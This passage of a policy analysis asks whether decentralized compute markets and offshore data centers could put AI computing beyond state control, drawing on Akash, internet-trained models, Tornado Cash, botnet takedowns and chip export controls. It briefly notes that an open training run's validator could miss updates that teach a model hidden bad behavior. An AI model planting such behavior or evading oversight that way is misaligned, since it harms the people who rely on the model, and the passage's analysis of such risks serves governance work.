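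Some networks also require a stake, a deposit that the provider loses if the network catches it cheating. The stake has to be large when checks are rare. If faking a job saves the provider an amount G and the network checks a fraction p of jobs, the stake must be more than G(1 − p)/p for cheating to lose money on average. A provider that could save $100 by cheating, with a 5 percent chance of being caught, would have to stake more than $1,900. Few owners of a single gaming computer would want to lock up that much. Akash's providers put down a deposit with each bid, but Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* explains that they get it back when the bid closes. The deposit discourages frivolous bids and does not depend on the quality of the work.

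Secure hardware is the most ambitious check. Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't read, and can sign a statement, called an attestation, of what they are running. Osuri acknowledges in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that before Akash offered this, its customers relied on providers' reputations, security audits and the assumption that nobody would bother to look inside their programs. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute* still labels the feature experimental. A description of the feature on a jobs site, Simplify's *Akash Network*, says the demonstration isolates a model but performs no attestation, so the customer gets no proof that the secure hardware is there.

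The hardware has flaws too. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports the technology, finds that the number of known vulnerabilities grows every year and that attestation doesn't work at scale. A stranger's computer is hard to secure because its operator, the person the customer needs protection from, has physical access and unlimited time to tamper with it. Large cloud companies can give better assurance against physical attacks, but according to *TEE engineering Part 1*, customers then have to trust the companies' closed attestation services. Even without a cloud company, customers have to trust the chipmaker, usually Intel or AMD, so the strongest check available to a permissionless market depends on a few very large firms.

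Akash's customers have "no trustworthy, on-chain signal for provider quality or authenticity", according to a 2026 summary of its engineering plans published on Polkachu. The summary also describes a new verification scheme meant to provide such a signal.

### What "permissionless" means

A market is permissionless if anyone who follows the software's rules can use it or supply machines to it without prior approval. The term describes the protocol, the set of rules that the network's computers share. Most customers deal with businesses built around the protocol, and these may require approval.

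On Akash, anyone can post a request by sending a transaction to the blockchain. But paying by credit card requires using a website, Akash Console, and so depends on the cooperation of the website's operator and a card company. Paying in cryptocurrency requires AKT, the network's token. IndieBuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026) lists the main places to buy it, including Coinbase and Kraken, which check their customers' identities. Osmosis, also on the list, is a permissionless protocol, but buyers must already have another cryptocurrency to use it.

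Providers can also refuse work, since they choose which requests to bid on, may have their own terms, and can end a lease. Overclock Labs, a company, develops Akash and speaks for it in public, as in Akash Network's *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices*. The rules can change too. In March 2026 the network adopted its current payment system after a vote with 99.7 percent in favor, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*.

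The open protocol lets a customer get around any single refusal. If the website blocks them, they can write to the blockchain directly, and if one provider won't bid, another might. They still need tokens and at least one willing provider.

People also use "permissionless" loosely. In 2026 the startup Pluralis Research trained a language model on volunteers' machines connected over the internet, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) calls the run permissionless. But every machine had to be admitted by a program named the Authorizer, which the paper describes as a gatekeeper. The Authorizer checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned it part of the model, and issued credentials that expired unless Pluralis renewed them. Of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join, 404 never got in, usually because the run was full. Anyone could apply, but Pluralis decided who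 took part, so the run was not permissionless in the sense used here.

### How much computing the markets have

Akash publishes more about its size than most compute markets. The table combines an old capacity page from Akash Network, averages that TokenPost took from the research firm Messari, and a later snapshot from IndieBuidl.

| Date | Providers | GPUs | GPUs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 73 | 645 | 427 |
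| First quarter of 2026 | 58 | 334 | 84 |
| June 23, 2026 | 61 | 249 | 119 |

Akash Network grew to more than 1,000 GPUs, according to its review of 2025, but its average capacity then fell by more than half in one quarter. TokenPost puts utilization in early 2026 at 33.7 percent, but the counts it reports work out to 25 percent.

Some of these GPUs may be hard to rent. In their review *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel found no H100s or newer H200s available. They then asked for an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, and gave up after a few hours without a bid. They concluded that Akash was basically not ready for any workload.

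By early 2026, customers had spent a total of $5 million on Akash, according to Javed. That would buy about 170 H100s at $30,000 each. Daily revenue has since risen, from about $2,300 in February to $4,950 in May, according to a governance proposal quoted by IndieBuidl.

Most of Akash's machines are in ordinary commercial buildings. Akash Network's *Core Concepts* defines a provider as a data center. A program called Homenode lets people rent out gaming graphics cards from home, but it only opened for early access in February 2026.

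The other well-known markets are hard to compare with Akash because they do different things. Render mainly serves artists who need to render 3D models as finished images. Golem, one of the oldest, has mostly rented out ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to large AI models. io.net focuses on AI and has claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs, but it is much less clear how many of them do paid work. Akash's experience is a reason to be careful with such totals, since customers can't necessarily rent every listed GPU.

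Bittensor is more a collection of competitions than a rental market. Each of its "subnets" sets a task and pays participants in tokens for doing it well. One subnet trained the largest model discussed below, with an average of 24 participants at a time. Each was supposed to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, so the subnet had about 195 B200s, equivalent to roughly 440 H100s.

Akash's 249 GPUs would have about 0.13 percent of the capacity of Google's Omaha site even if they were all H100s, and many are gaming cards. The Bittensor subnet has 0.2 percent of Omaha's capacity. io.net claims to have more chips than Omaha, but their combined speed may not match Omaha's.

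The world has no shortage of GPUs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. But training an AI model doesn't split easily into pieces that each volunteer can finish alone, as Folding@home's work did.

### Training one model on distant machines

In ordinary training, each group of accelerators processes different text with its own copy of the model, and the groups combine their results after every step. A step can take less than a second. Avraham and colleagues estimate that combining the results once over a home internet connection would take tens of minutes, so the accelerators would spend nearly all their time waiting.

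Low-communication training makes these exchanges much rarer and smaller. Each participant starts with the same model, trains it alone for a while, and works out how its copy has changed. It sends the others a compressed version of the change. Everyone then averages the changes, applies the result to the model they started from, and begins another round. In symbols, if θ is the model's weights at the start of a round and Δ₁ to Δ_R are the changes from R participants, the new weights are

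θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R)/R

Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often cut communication by a factor of as much as 500.

The largest model trained this way, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes rounds in which participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the accelerators were busy nearly 95 percent of the time. Compression made each update more than 146 times smaller.

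Participants probably had faster connections than most homes. An update would be about 288 gigabytes uncompressed, and compression reduces it to about 2 gigabytes. Each participant had to download up to 20 selected updates each round. Downloading 20 in 70 seconds takes around 4.5 gigabits per second. The paper assumes a limit of 500 megabits per second, which would fit only if it applied to each chip rather than to each participant.

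Anyone could join, but participants also needed hardware that hardly any hobbyist could afford, because each had to hold the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or more than a terabyte for a model this size, and a server with eight B200s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

To use smaller machines, Pluralis divided its model into seven consecutive parts and gave each machine one. The machines passed intermediate results to each other over the internet, compressed a hundredfold. Avraham and colleagues emphasize that no participant ever holds the full model this way, but Pluralis itself did, because it ran machines for every part. It supplied all the machines for the first and last parts and about two-fifths of the machines overall, and only its machines did the averaging.

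An open training run also has to deal with participants who send in useless or harmful updates. Covenant-72B used a validator, a program that tested a sample of updates by checking whether each one made the model better at predicting text. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to the participant with the improvement on other text. An update copied from another participant would tend to help no more on the assigned text than on other text, and the participant who sent it would lose points. This checking takes much less computation than repeating the training. But an update could improve the model's predictions and still teach it hidden bad behavior, which a test of average performance could easily miss. The design also relied on Cloudflare, an American company whose storage service held every update.

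### How good the models are

The table lists the main models that groups have trained over the internet. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Participants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 at once, all approved in advance | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved in advance | 24.2% |
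| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 in total, about 24 at once | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributed machines, about 60 at once | – |

Covenant-72B was a big improvement on the earlier models. Its MMLU score is slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, and Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models had different training data. Still, the comparison suggests that training over the internet did not badly hurt the model's performance.

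But Llama 2 was already well behind GPT-4 when Meta released it in July 2023. Covenant-72B matched it in March 2026, which put Covenant-72B roughly three years behind the best models. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B solved 26 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Leading models could solve nearly all of them by early 2025. In 2025 another startup, Prime Intellect, was aiming to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year, but none of the models in the table is close to that level.

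Most of this gap is probably due to scale. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B. That is a twentieth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Meta used about 80 times as much for Llama 3 405B in 2024, on 16,384 H100s. Going by the length of its rounds, Covenant-72B trained for about 80 days, so the same participants would have needed nearly 18 years for a run the size of Meta's. Their servers also could not have held a model that large.

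Pluralis-8B was meant more to test the method than to produce a good model, and Avraham and colleagues judge it by how closely its training followed that of a similar model in a data center. Pluralis-8B did slightly worse, but the comparison covered less than half of the training. Both models used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't show how much compression hurt performance. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as much text as a cluster of H100s would, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power for the same work. The machines' combined nominal speed equaled that of only about 40 H100s.

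Whether this costs more in dollars is harder to say, since gaming cards are cheap and some would otherwise be idle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the results as promising, particularly for models of a few billion parameters, but calls for a standard way to compare full costs. Researchers generally find that large training runs across distant sites are feasible at some extra cost. In response, they propose measures such as inspections and AI chip registries. Ansari reviews many of these measures.

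Better methods may not close the gap between volunteer networks and the leading companies, because the companies can use them too. OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centers, and Kryś and colleagues expect the firms with the most chips to stay ahead. A volunteer network would have to narrow the gap in hardware, and so far the volunteers' hardware amounts to a fraction of a percent of one site.

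### Running a model is easier to spread out

Ten providers can each run their own copy of a model and answer customers' questions without communicating, and if one disappears, the other nine carry on. Training is different because every participant's work has to end up in the same model, so late updates can hurt the result. In simulations from *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026), a small model learned about as well as usual when 86 percent of updates arrived in time, but quality fell sharply once the share dropped below roughly 60 percent.

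*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that running a model is harder than training one in one respect, because customers are waiting for the answer, while nobody minds a short delay in training. The delay is a problem only if the model is too big for one provider's machine. A normal language model produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through the whole model. If three distant machines each hold a third of the model and every hop between them takes 30 milliseconds, the three hops per token add 90 seconds to a 1,000-token answer.

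Toth and Oprisa get around this with a different kind of model that produces a whole passage in each pass through the machines. They tested the speed of one with the dimensions of a 76-billion-parameter model across three machines on the public internet. They have trained only small models of this kind, so it is unknown whether a large one would produce good text.

Most customers won't need such techniques, because a single machine can hold a large model. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of around 20 billion parameters at one byte each. A server like those Covenant-72B's participants used has over 1.4 terabytes, enough to run a trillion-parameter model.

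People already use Akash this way. In early 2026, its model-hosting service, AkashML, was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, a site that routes requests to many competing hosts. That is about 20,000 tokens a second, which 20 accelerators could handle at the 1,000 tokens per second assumed for each accelerator on the barge.

Customers can only run models whose weights they have, and the leading American companies keep theirs secret. AkashML offers models whose developers have published the weights, such as Llama, Qwen and GLM. Those developers trained them in large data centers, and the best are far more capable than any model trained on a decentralized network. The markets can therefore run much better models than they can produce, but they depend on developers with large data centers continuing to publish weights.

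## Enforcing law against a network with no operator

Every machine in a decentralized compute market is on some state's territory, so the first two premises of the argument for escape are false for each individual machine. The best case for escape rests on the third premise, that no state can enforce its will. Suppose a thousand people in forty countries rent out their computers through a shared protocol. A court in one country can order the owners there to stop, but owners elsewhere will carry on and new ones can join. Nobody can turn off the whole network, so a court order to do so would be pointless, and getting forty governments to act together could take years.

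States have already tried to suppress several networks like this, though none of them rented out AI chips.

### Tornado Cash and the 2022 sanctions

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain where anyone can see every payment. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) explain how it works in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*. A user sends a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), to a shared pool, along with a code derived from a secret number. Later the user proves that they know the secret number behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and withdraws the same sum to a new address. Matching the withdrawal to its deposit is easy if only one person has used the pool, but very hard if thousands have.

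The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. At first the developers could change them. In 2020 they permanently removed this power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to the appeals ruling *Van Loon versus Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). After that, nobody could alter or delete the pools.

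The US government sanctioned Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. Prosecutors later put the criminal proceeds at more than $1 billion, so the larger figure probably included many lawful transfers. The sanctions prohibited Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash and prohibited anyone from doing so within the United States. The Treasury complained that Tornado Cash had failed to impose effective controls on money laundering. By then nobody could add controls to the pools, although the developers could still have changed the website most people used to reach them.

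### Whether anyone owns the software

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. One had used it to donate to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers would trace the payment to him. A district court ruled for the government in August 2023, but the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on November 26, 2024.

The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership involves some control, such as the power to keep others out. Nobody has that power over the pools. Willett disagreed with the district court's comparison of the pools to a vending machine, which makes an offer to anyone who puts in a coin, because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

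The ruling only interprets a 1977 law, which the court said Congress could update, and it covers only the contracts that nobody can change. Tornado Cash had other contracts that its developers could still disconnect, including one that kept a register of relayers, the middlemen who submit withdrawals for a fee.

A compute market would get little protection from this reasoning. An accelerator is plainly property, and its owner can unplug it. The software may not be protected either, since users of a network like Akash can vote to change its rules.

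The Treasury didn't appeal, and it lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025 (Reuters, *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*). Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) notes that the Treasury said it had used its discretion in a case with "novel legal and policy issues", which avoided conceding that it had lacked the power to impose the sanctions. The following month the district court in Texas declared the sanctions unlawful anyway and barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

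### Prosecuting the developers

The government also prosecuted the people who wrote the software. Police arrested Roman Storm, a cofounder and naturalized US citizen, in August 2023. After a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted him on August 6, 2025 of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) reports that the jury couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Prosecutors could retry him on both because the jury had not acquitted him.

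Lawyers disagree about what the conviction means for other programmers. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes Storm as knowingly running a business that moved criminal money. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) draws the practical lesson that people who develop or operate mixers should find out whether they need a license. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

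A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, another developer, who was living in the Netherlands, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. The Fifth Circuit treated the developers' lack of control as a reason the sanctions law didn't apply, but the Dutch judges held it against Pertsev because he and his colleagues had chosen to build something that nobody could stop. The United States has not managed to arrest the third developer charged, Roman Semenov, who is Russian.

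Prosecuting someone for running a mixer is easier when the mixer plainly has an operator. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer that took custody of its customers' coins, and in September 2026 an appeals court in Washington upheld his conviction. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the appeal dealt with whether the case belonged in Washington and whether the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable. In Storm's case, the developers were known, and the dispute was over whether they were running anything.

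None of these prosecutions stopped the pools, which would have kept working if all three men had gone to prison.

### How many users left

The sanctions had a much bigger effect on Tornado Cash's users than on its software. Three studies found large drops in use, though they used different measures and periods. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits fell by about 83 percent in the first weeks. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put the fall in transaction volume at about 72 percent. Cristodaro and colleagues found that weekly transactions fell by more than 90 percent within a month on each of three blockchains, including Ethereum.

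Cristodaro and colleagues suggest several reasons. Makers of cryptocurrency wallets blocked the Tornado Cash website or displayed warnings. Some companies that pass users' transactions to the blockchain refused to handle them, and well-known developers publicly distanced themselves. The researchers had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison, so they couldn't separate these causes. They also couldn't see how many people switched to another way of hiding their money.

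The drop in the number of people using Tornado Cash is much clearer than the drop in the amount of money it held. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But their totals for deposits and withdrawals imply that the pools still held about 148,000 ether in June 2025. Brownworth and colleagues found that the amount in every pool except the largest rose above its level before the sanctions.

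Some of those who stayed had a lot of money. Between August 9 and October 1, 2022, 487 addresses deposited about $62.6 million, an average of nearly $129,000 each. People could still reach the pools by typing commands after the official website was gone. The Fifth Circuit pointed out that the sanctions didn't even stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their funds. The sanctions probably drove away mostly people who had something to lose by breaking American law, which also hurt those who remained, because transactions are easier to trace among fewer users.

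Ending the sanctions didn't bring the users back. Cristodaro and colleagues describe a limited recovery in their summary, but their weekly figures show no visible rebound by June 2025.

Ethereum kept processing Tornado Cash transactions after the sanctions, although Ethermine, the group that had previously processed the most of them, stopped. Since late 2022, specialized firms called builders have assembled most of Ethereum's blocks. Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose over the period they studied. But some large builders started excluding the transactions after the district court's ruling in August 2023, which left two builders responsible for over half of the blocks that still included them. The researchers call this fragile. Still, a transaction needs only one willing builder, and earlier research they cite found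 that sanctioned transactions took only seconds longer to go through.

### File sharing

Copyright owners have been fighting networks of this kind for much longer. Napster kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers, which gave American courts an obvious target, and it shut down in July 2001. Its successors had no central index and let users' computers search each other directly. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company that distributes software to promote copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement. Grokster closed that year, and a court shut down LimeWire, another popular program, in 2010. But BitTorrent, an open protocol used by many independent programs, survived.

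Record companies also pursued users, taking legal action against about 35,000 people in the United States from 2003 to 2008. Most people who shared music faced no legal action, and file sharing was still widespread when the companies ended the campaign.

Attacking websites had mixed results. Swedish police seized the servers of The Pirate Bay, a site for finding BitTorrent files, in 2006, but it was back within days. A court convicted the men behind it in 2009, and in 2012 the High Court in London ordered British internet providers to block it. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues found that this block did little to reduce piracy, since people went to other sites or got around it. They also found that blocking 53 sites at once in 2014 reduced piracy noticeably, which suggests that blocking works on people who won't make much effort to avoid it.

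File sharing was unusually hard to suppress because copying a song doesn't use it up. If the authorities removed a thousand copies and missed one, everyone could soon have the song again.

### Botnets

A botnet is a network of computers controlled by whoever infected them. Criminals design botnets to survive police action, and some have no central server. By 2014, GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had infected between 500,000 and a million computers, which passed commands to each other. The US Justice Department obtained court orders that let it redirect the computers to a government-controlled server. With help from police in more than ten countries, it took control of the network from the criminals. The alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, lives in Russia and has never stood trial.

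American law has made such operations easier since December 2016, when a federal rule of criminal procedure began letting one judge approve a remote search of hacked computers in five or more court districts. In August 2023 the FBI took over a botnet called Qakbot, identified more than 700,000 infected computers around the world, and sent them a program that removed the malware. The effects of these operations don't always last. Police in eight countries took control of the Emotet botnet in January 2021, but it was active again by November.

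A network without a central server is therefore still vulnerable if its machines will accept instructions from an impostor. But police would have a harder time with a compute market than they had with botnets, because the owners of hijacked computers are victims who want the software gone, while a provider on Akash installed the network's software on purpose and could install it again. The rule on hacked computers also wouldn't cover a willing provider's machine, so the state would need an ordinary warrant or a court order, which it could get for machines on its own territory.

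### Applying pressure to a compute market

A government that wanted to suppress a compute market could use every method governments have tried on these other networks. The table gives the evidence for each.

| Point of pressure | What happened in earlier cases | Likely effect on a compute market |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Courts convicted two Tornado Cash developers, but the pools kept running | Fewer updates and repairs, though existing software would still work |
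| Websites and apps | Most Tornado Cash users left after wallets and websites cut off access | Fewer casual customers, though skilled ones could write to the blockchain directly |
| Exchanges | The Treasury told cryptocurrency firms to treat mixers as high-risk | Providers would struggle to turn tokens into money for electricity and rent |
| Providers | Police removed hijacked computers from botnets in large numbers | Less computing power with each machine that left |
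| Internet access | Blocking one piracy site did little, but blocking many at once did more | Harder for customers to reach providers, except through a VPN |

Providers are the most important of these because a compute market, unlike a ledger such as Ethereum's, loses computing power with every accelerator removed. Every full copy of a ledger contains the whole record, and an ordinary computer with a large disk can store one. If governments shut down 99 of every 100 copies, the rest would still hold every transaction, whereas removing 99 of every 100 accelerators would leave a compute market with 1 percent of its computing power.

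Training would suffer most. With a tenth of its participants, Covenant-72B's 80-day run would have taken more than two years, and by then the model would have been even further behind. Kryś and colleagues note that a peer-to-peer training network can reorganize itself when a machine fails and accept a replacement. That keeps the run going, but the lost capacity returns only if somebody supplies another accelerator.

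Akash's ledger could keep running after its market failed. If all 61 of its providers left, the blockchain could still record a customer's request for a GPU, but nobody would bid to supply it.

Providers also can't hide very well, because strangers have to be able to find them. An investigator could post a request, accept the lowest bid and learn the provider's internet address. The authorities could then ask the internet company who the customer was. A provider could hide its address with a VPN, but investigators could still trace a data center full of accelerators through its landlord or its large electricity bill.

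The difference between a ledger and compute matters much less for someone who only wants to run an existing model. One willing provider with a large server might be enough, as one willing builder was enough for a Tornado Cash transaction. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself spread its capabilities widely, because running it at scale takes specialized hardware, most of it in large clusters where governments can intervene. They worry that a true peer-to-peer network would remove this point of intervention. No training network was fully decentralized when they wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both still relied on companies.

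### Objections to enforcement

Punishing people for writing software may violate their right to free speech. American courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer code, and a programmer who publishes a useful tool can't control who uses it. The Tornado Cash users lost their free-speech and due-process claims in the district court and didn't appeal them, so the Fifth Circuit never considered either. The court did notice that the sanctions could unfairly make people lawbreakers for receiving money they never asked for, since anyone can send cryptocurrency to a stranger through Tornado Cash.

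Governments can avoid much of this problem by targeting conduct instead of code. Even under the sanctions, the Treasury allowed people to interact with Tornado Cash's open-source code as long as they didn't use it for transactions. The jury convicted Storm only on a charge about running a business. But the line is hard to draw when a developer publishes code, maintains a website for it and profits from its success, and the jury's deadlock suggests that reasonable people can disagree about where it falls. With compute, a government has less need to prosecute developers, because it can regulate the people who rent out the machines. They are running a business, and states license many businesses without raising serious free-speech problems.

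A market might also have too many providers to pursue, as the record companies found when even 35,000 cases didn't stop people sharing music. But existing compute markets are far smaller, and most of the useful hardware belongs to people who own a lot of it. Unlike a teenager sharing songs, the owner of a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars has an investment to protect and needs income from it. A few prosecutions, or a rule that exchanges must refuse a market's tokens, might persuade most such owners to leave. This would work less well if home computers became good enough to run powerful models, because a market could then draw on millions of small providers.

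The hardest objection to answer is that some states won't cooperate. Russia has not handed over Bogachev, and a government that welcomed a compute market could let providers operate openly and protect them from foreign courts. Other states could still punish their own residents for using the market and order internet companies to block the providers' known addresses, but they could not switch off the machines. The network would then depend on the protection of the state hosting its remaining hardware, much as a ship depends on its flag state.

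## Replacement chips, owners' nationality and protecting states

A government that sheltered a compute market could keep foreign police away from the machines, but very few governments could supply replacements. Data centers on barges and satellites also have trouble getting new machines. The people who run them are citizens of some country and usually have bank accounts on land, so governments can still put pressure on them.

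### Who makes accelerators

American companies design most accelerators, and TSMC makes nearly all of them, in factories that are mostly in Taiwan and rely on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes another bottleneck. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, a very fast kind that comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC is investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but these won't help an operator who wants to avoid the United States and its partners.

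Designing a new chip wouldn't help much either. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. A small newcomer would have to outbid them for both.

The main alternative supplier is Huawei, which built a separate supply chain in China after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Its Ascend series made up about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. One Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An operator could ask China for chips, but China doesn't have enough to meet its own demand.

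### What the export controls cover

The United States restricts exports of finished AI chips to China. With several allies, it also restricts exports of chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory and the processor dies that go into accelerators.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends these controls to remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers, "wherever located", that will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This would include data centers on the high seas. The rule also applies when the customer is a subsidiary based elsewhere whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of these places.

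Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to the combined total of data centers that share work over a network as a unified whole. Three of Panthalassa's planned nodes, with about 285 accelerators each, could therefore exceed it if they worked together for a Chinese customer.

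The rule also applies to chips that someone has already bought. If a barge started serving a large Chinese customer two years after its launch, its owner or operator would need a license at that point, even if they had bought the chips from someone else. The United States claims authority over the hardware itself, in addition to any authority based on the owner's nationality or the ship's flag. Other governments may not accept this. In 1982, European governments protested when the United States applied its export rules to equipment that European companies were making for a Soviet gas pipeline, and President Reagan lifted the restrictions within months.

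The controls still allow a lot of offshore computing because they target China, not data havens. A European company with no customers in embargoed countries could probably buy 10,000 accelerators legally and put them on a barge. To prevent this, the United States would have to write a broader rule or restrict exports to that company by name.

Buyers can also evade the controls. Ansari points out that export controls rely on governments to check how buyers use chips after the sale and to detect shipments diverted through third countries, but give them no way to do either. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute and 66 times what the barge needs. A rich and patient operator could probably get a first set of chips illegally, and would then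 have to decide how badly it needed more.

### How quickly a cut-off fleet falls behind

If a fraction f of a fleet's chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after t years is (1 − f)^t. At Forethought's rate of 9 percent, 62 percent are left after five years.

Meta's training of Llama 3 405B in 2024 had the same rate. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and GPU memory caused another 72, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Across 16,384 GPUs, that is about 9 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year.

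Newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), also from Meta, describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Faulty GPUs caused 7.4 percent of the interruptions and GPU memory caused 22.9 percent. With eight GPUs in each server, these two causes together account for 3.2 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, about a third of the earlier rate.

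Neither figure measures how often chips fail permanently. Some chips that interrupt a job work again after a restart, so the permanent losses could be smaller. But Meta got its lower rate partly by quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs, and an isolated GPU may be permanently lost. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported a much higher hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month. Many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, even 2 percent a month would leave only 30 percent of the hardware working after five years.

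Meanwhile the rest of the world keeps buying chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that continues, the world's total will grow at about the same rate. With g as the yearly growth factor, a cut-off fleet's share of world compute after t years is its original share multiplied by

((1 − f)/g)^t

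Growth may well slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year and might not keep rising so fast. The table therefore also includes a much slower rate.

| Failures without replacement | Chips left after five years | Portion of original world share left, if world compute grows 2.5× a year | The same, at 1.5× a year |
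|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0% | 13% |
| 3.2% a year (Meta, 2026) | 85% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 9% a year (Meta, 2024) | 62% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 2% a month (IBM, low end) | 30% | 0.3% | 4% |

If a barge couldn't get new chips, growth elsewhere would shrink its share of the world's compute far more than breakdowns would. The world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so a barge with 10,000 H100s would have had one two-thousandth of the total. If global compute kept growing at its current rate, the barge would lose 99 percent of that share in five years even if none of its chips failed.

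This would be fatal for a company trying to train leading models. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. But a shrinking share doesn't reduce what the barge can do. With 85 percent of its chips, it could run the same model for 85 percent as many users as at the start, and a more efficient model might let it serve more.

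The operator could also buy spares. At an annual failure rate of 3.2 percent, keeping 10,000 accelerators running for five years would take about 1,600 spares. At $30,000 each, they would cost $48 million, compared with $300 million for the original chips. At 9 percent, the operator would need 4,500 spares, which would cost $135 million. Technicians could install them on a barge but not on a satellite.

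*SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators whose software, by July 2025, was recovering from 98 percent of hardware failures without human help. Repairing the broken machines was slower, mainly because the operators had to wait for the accelerator supplier to service them. An operator cut off from its supplier would have to do without that service or train its own repair crew.

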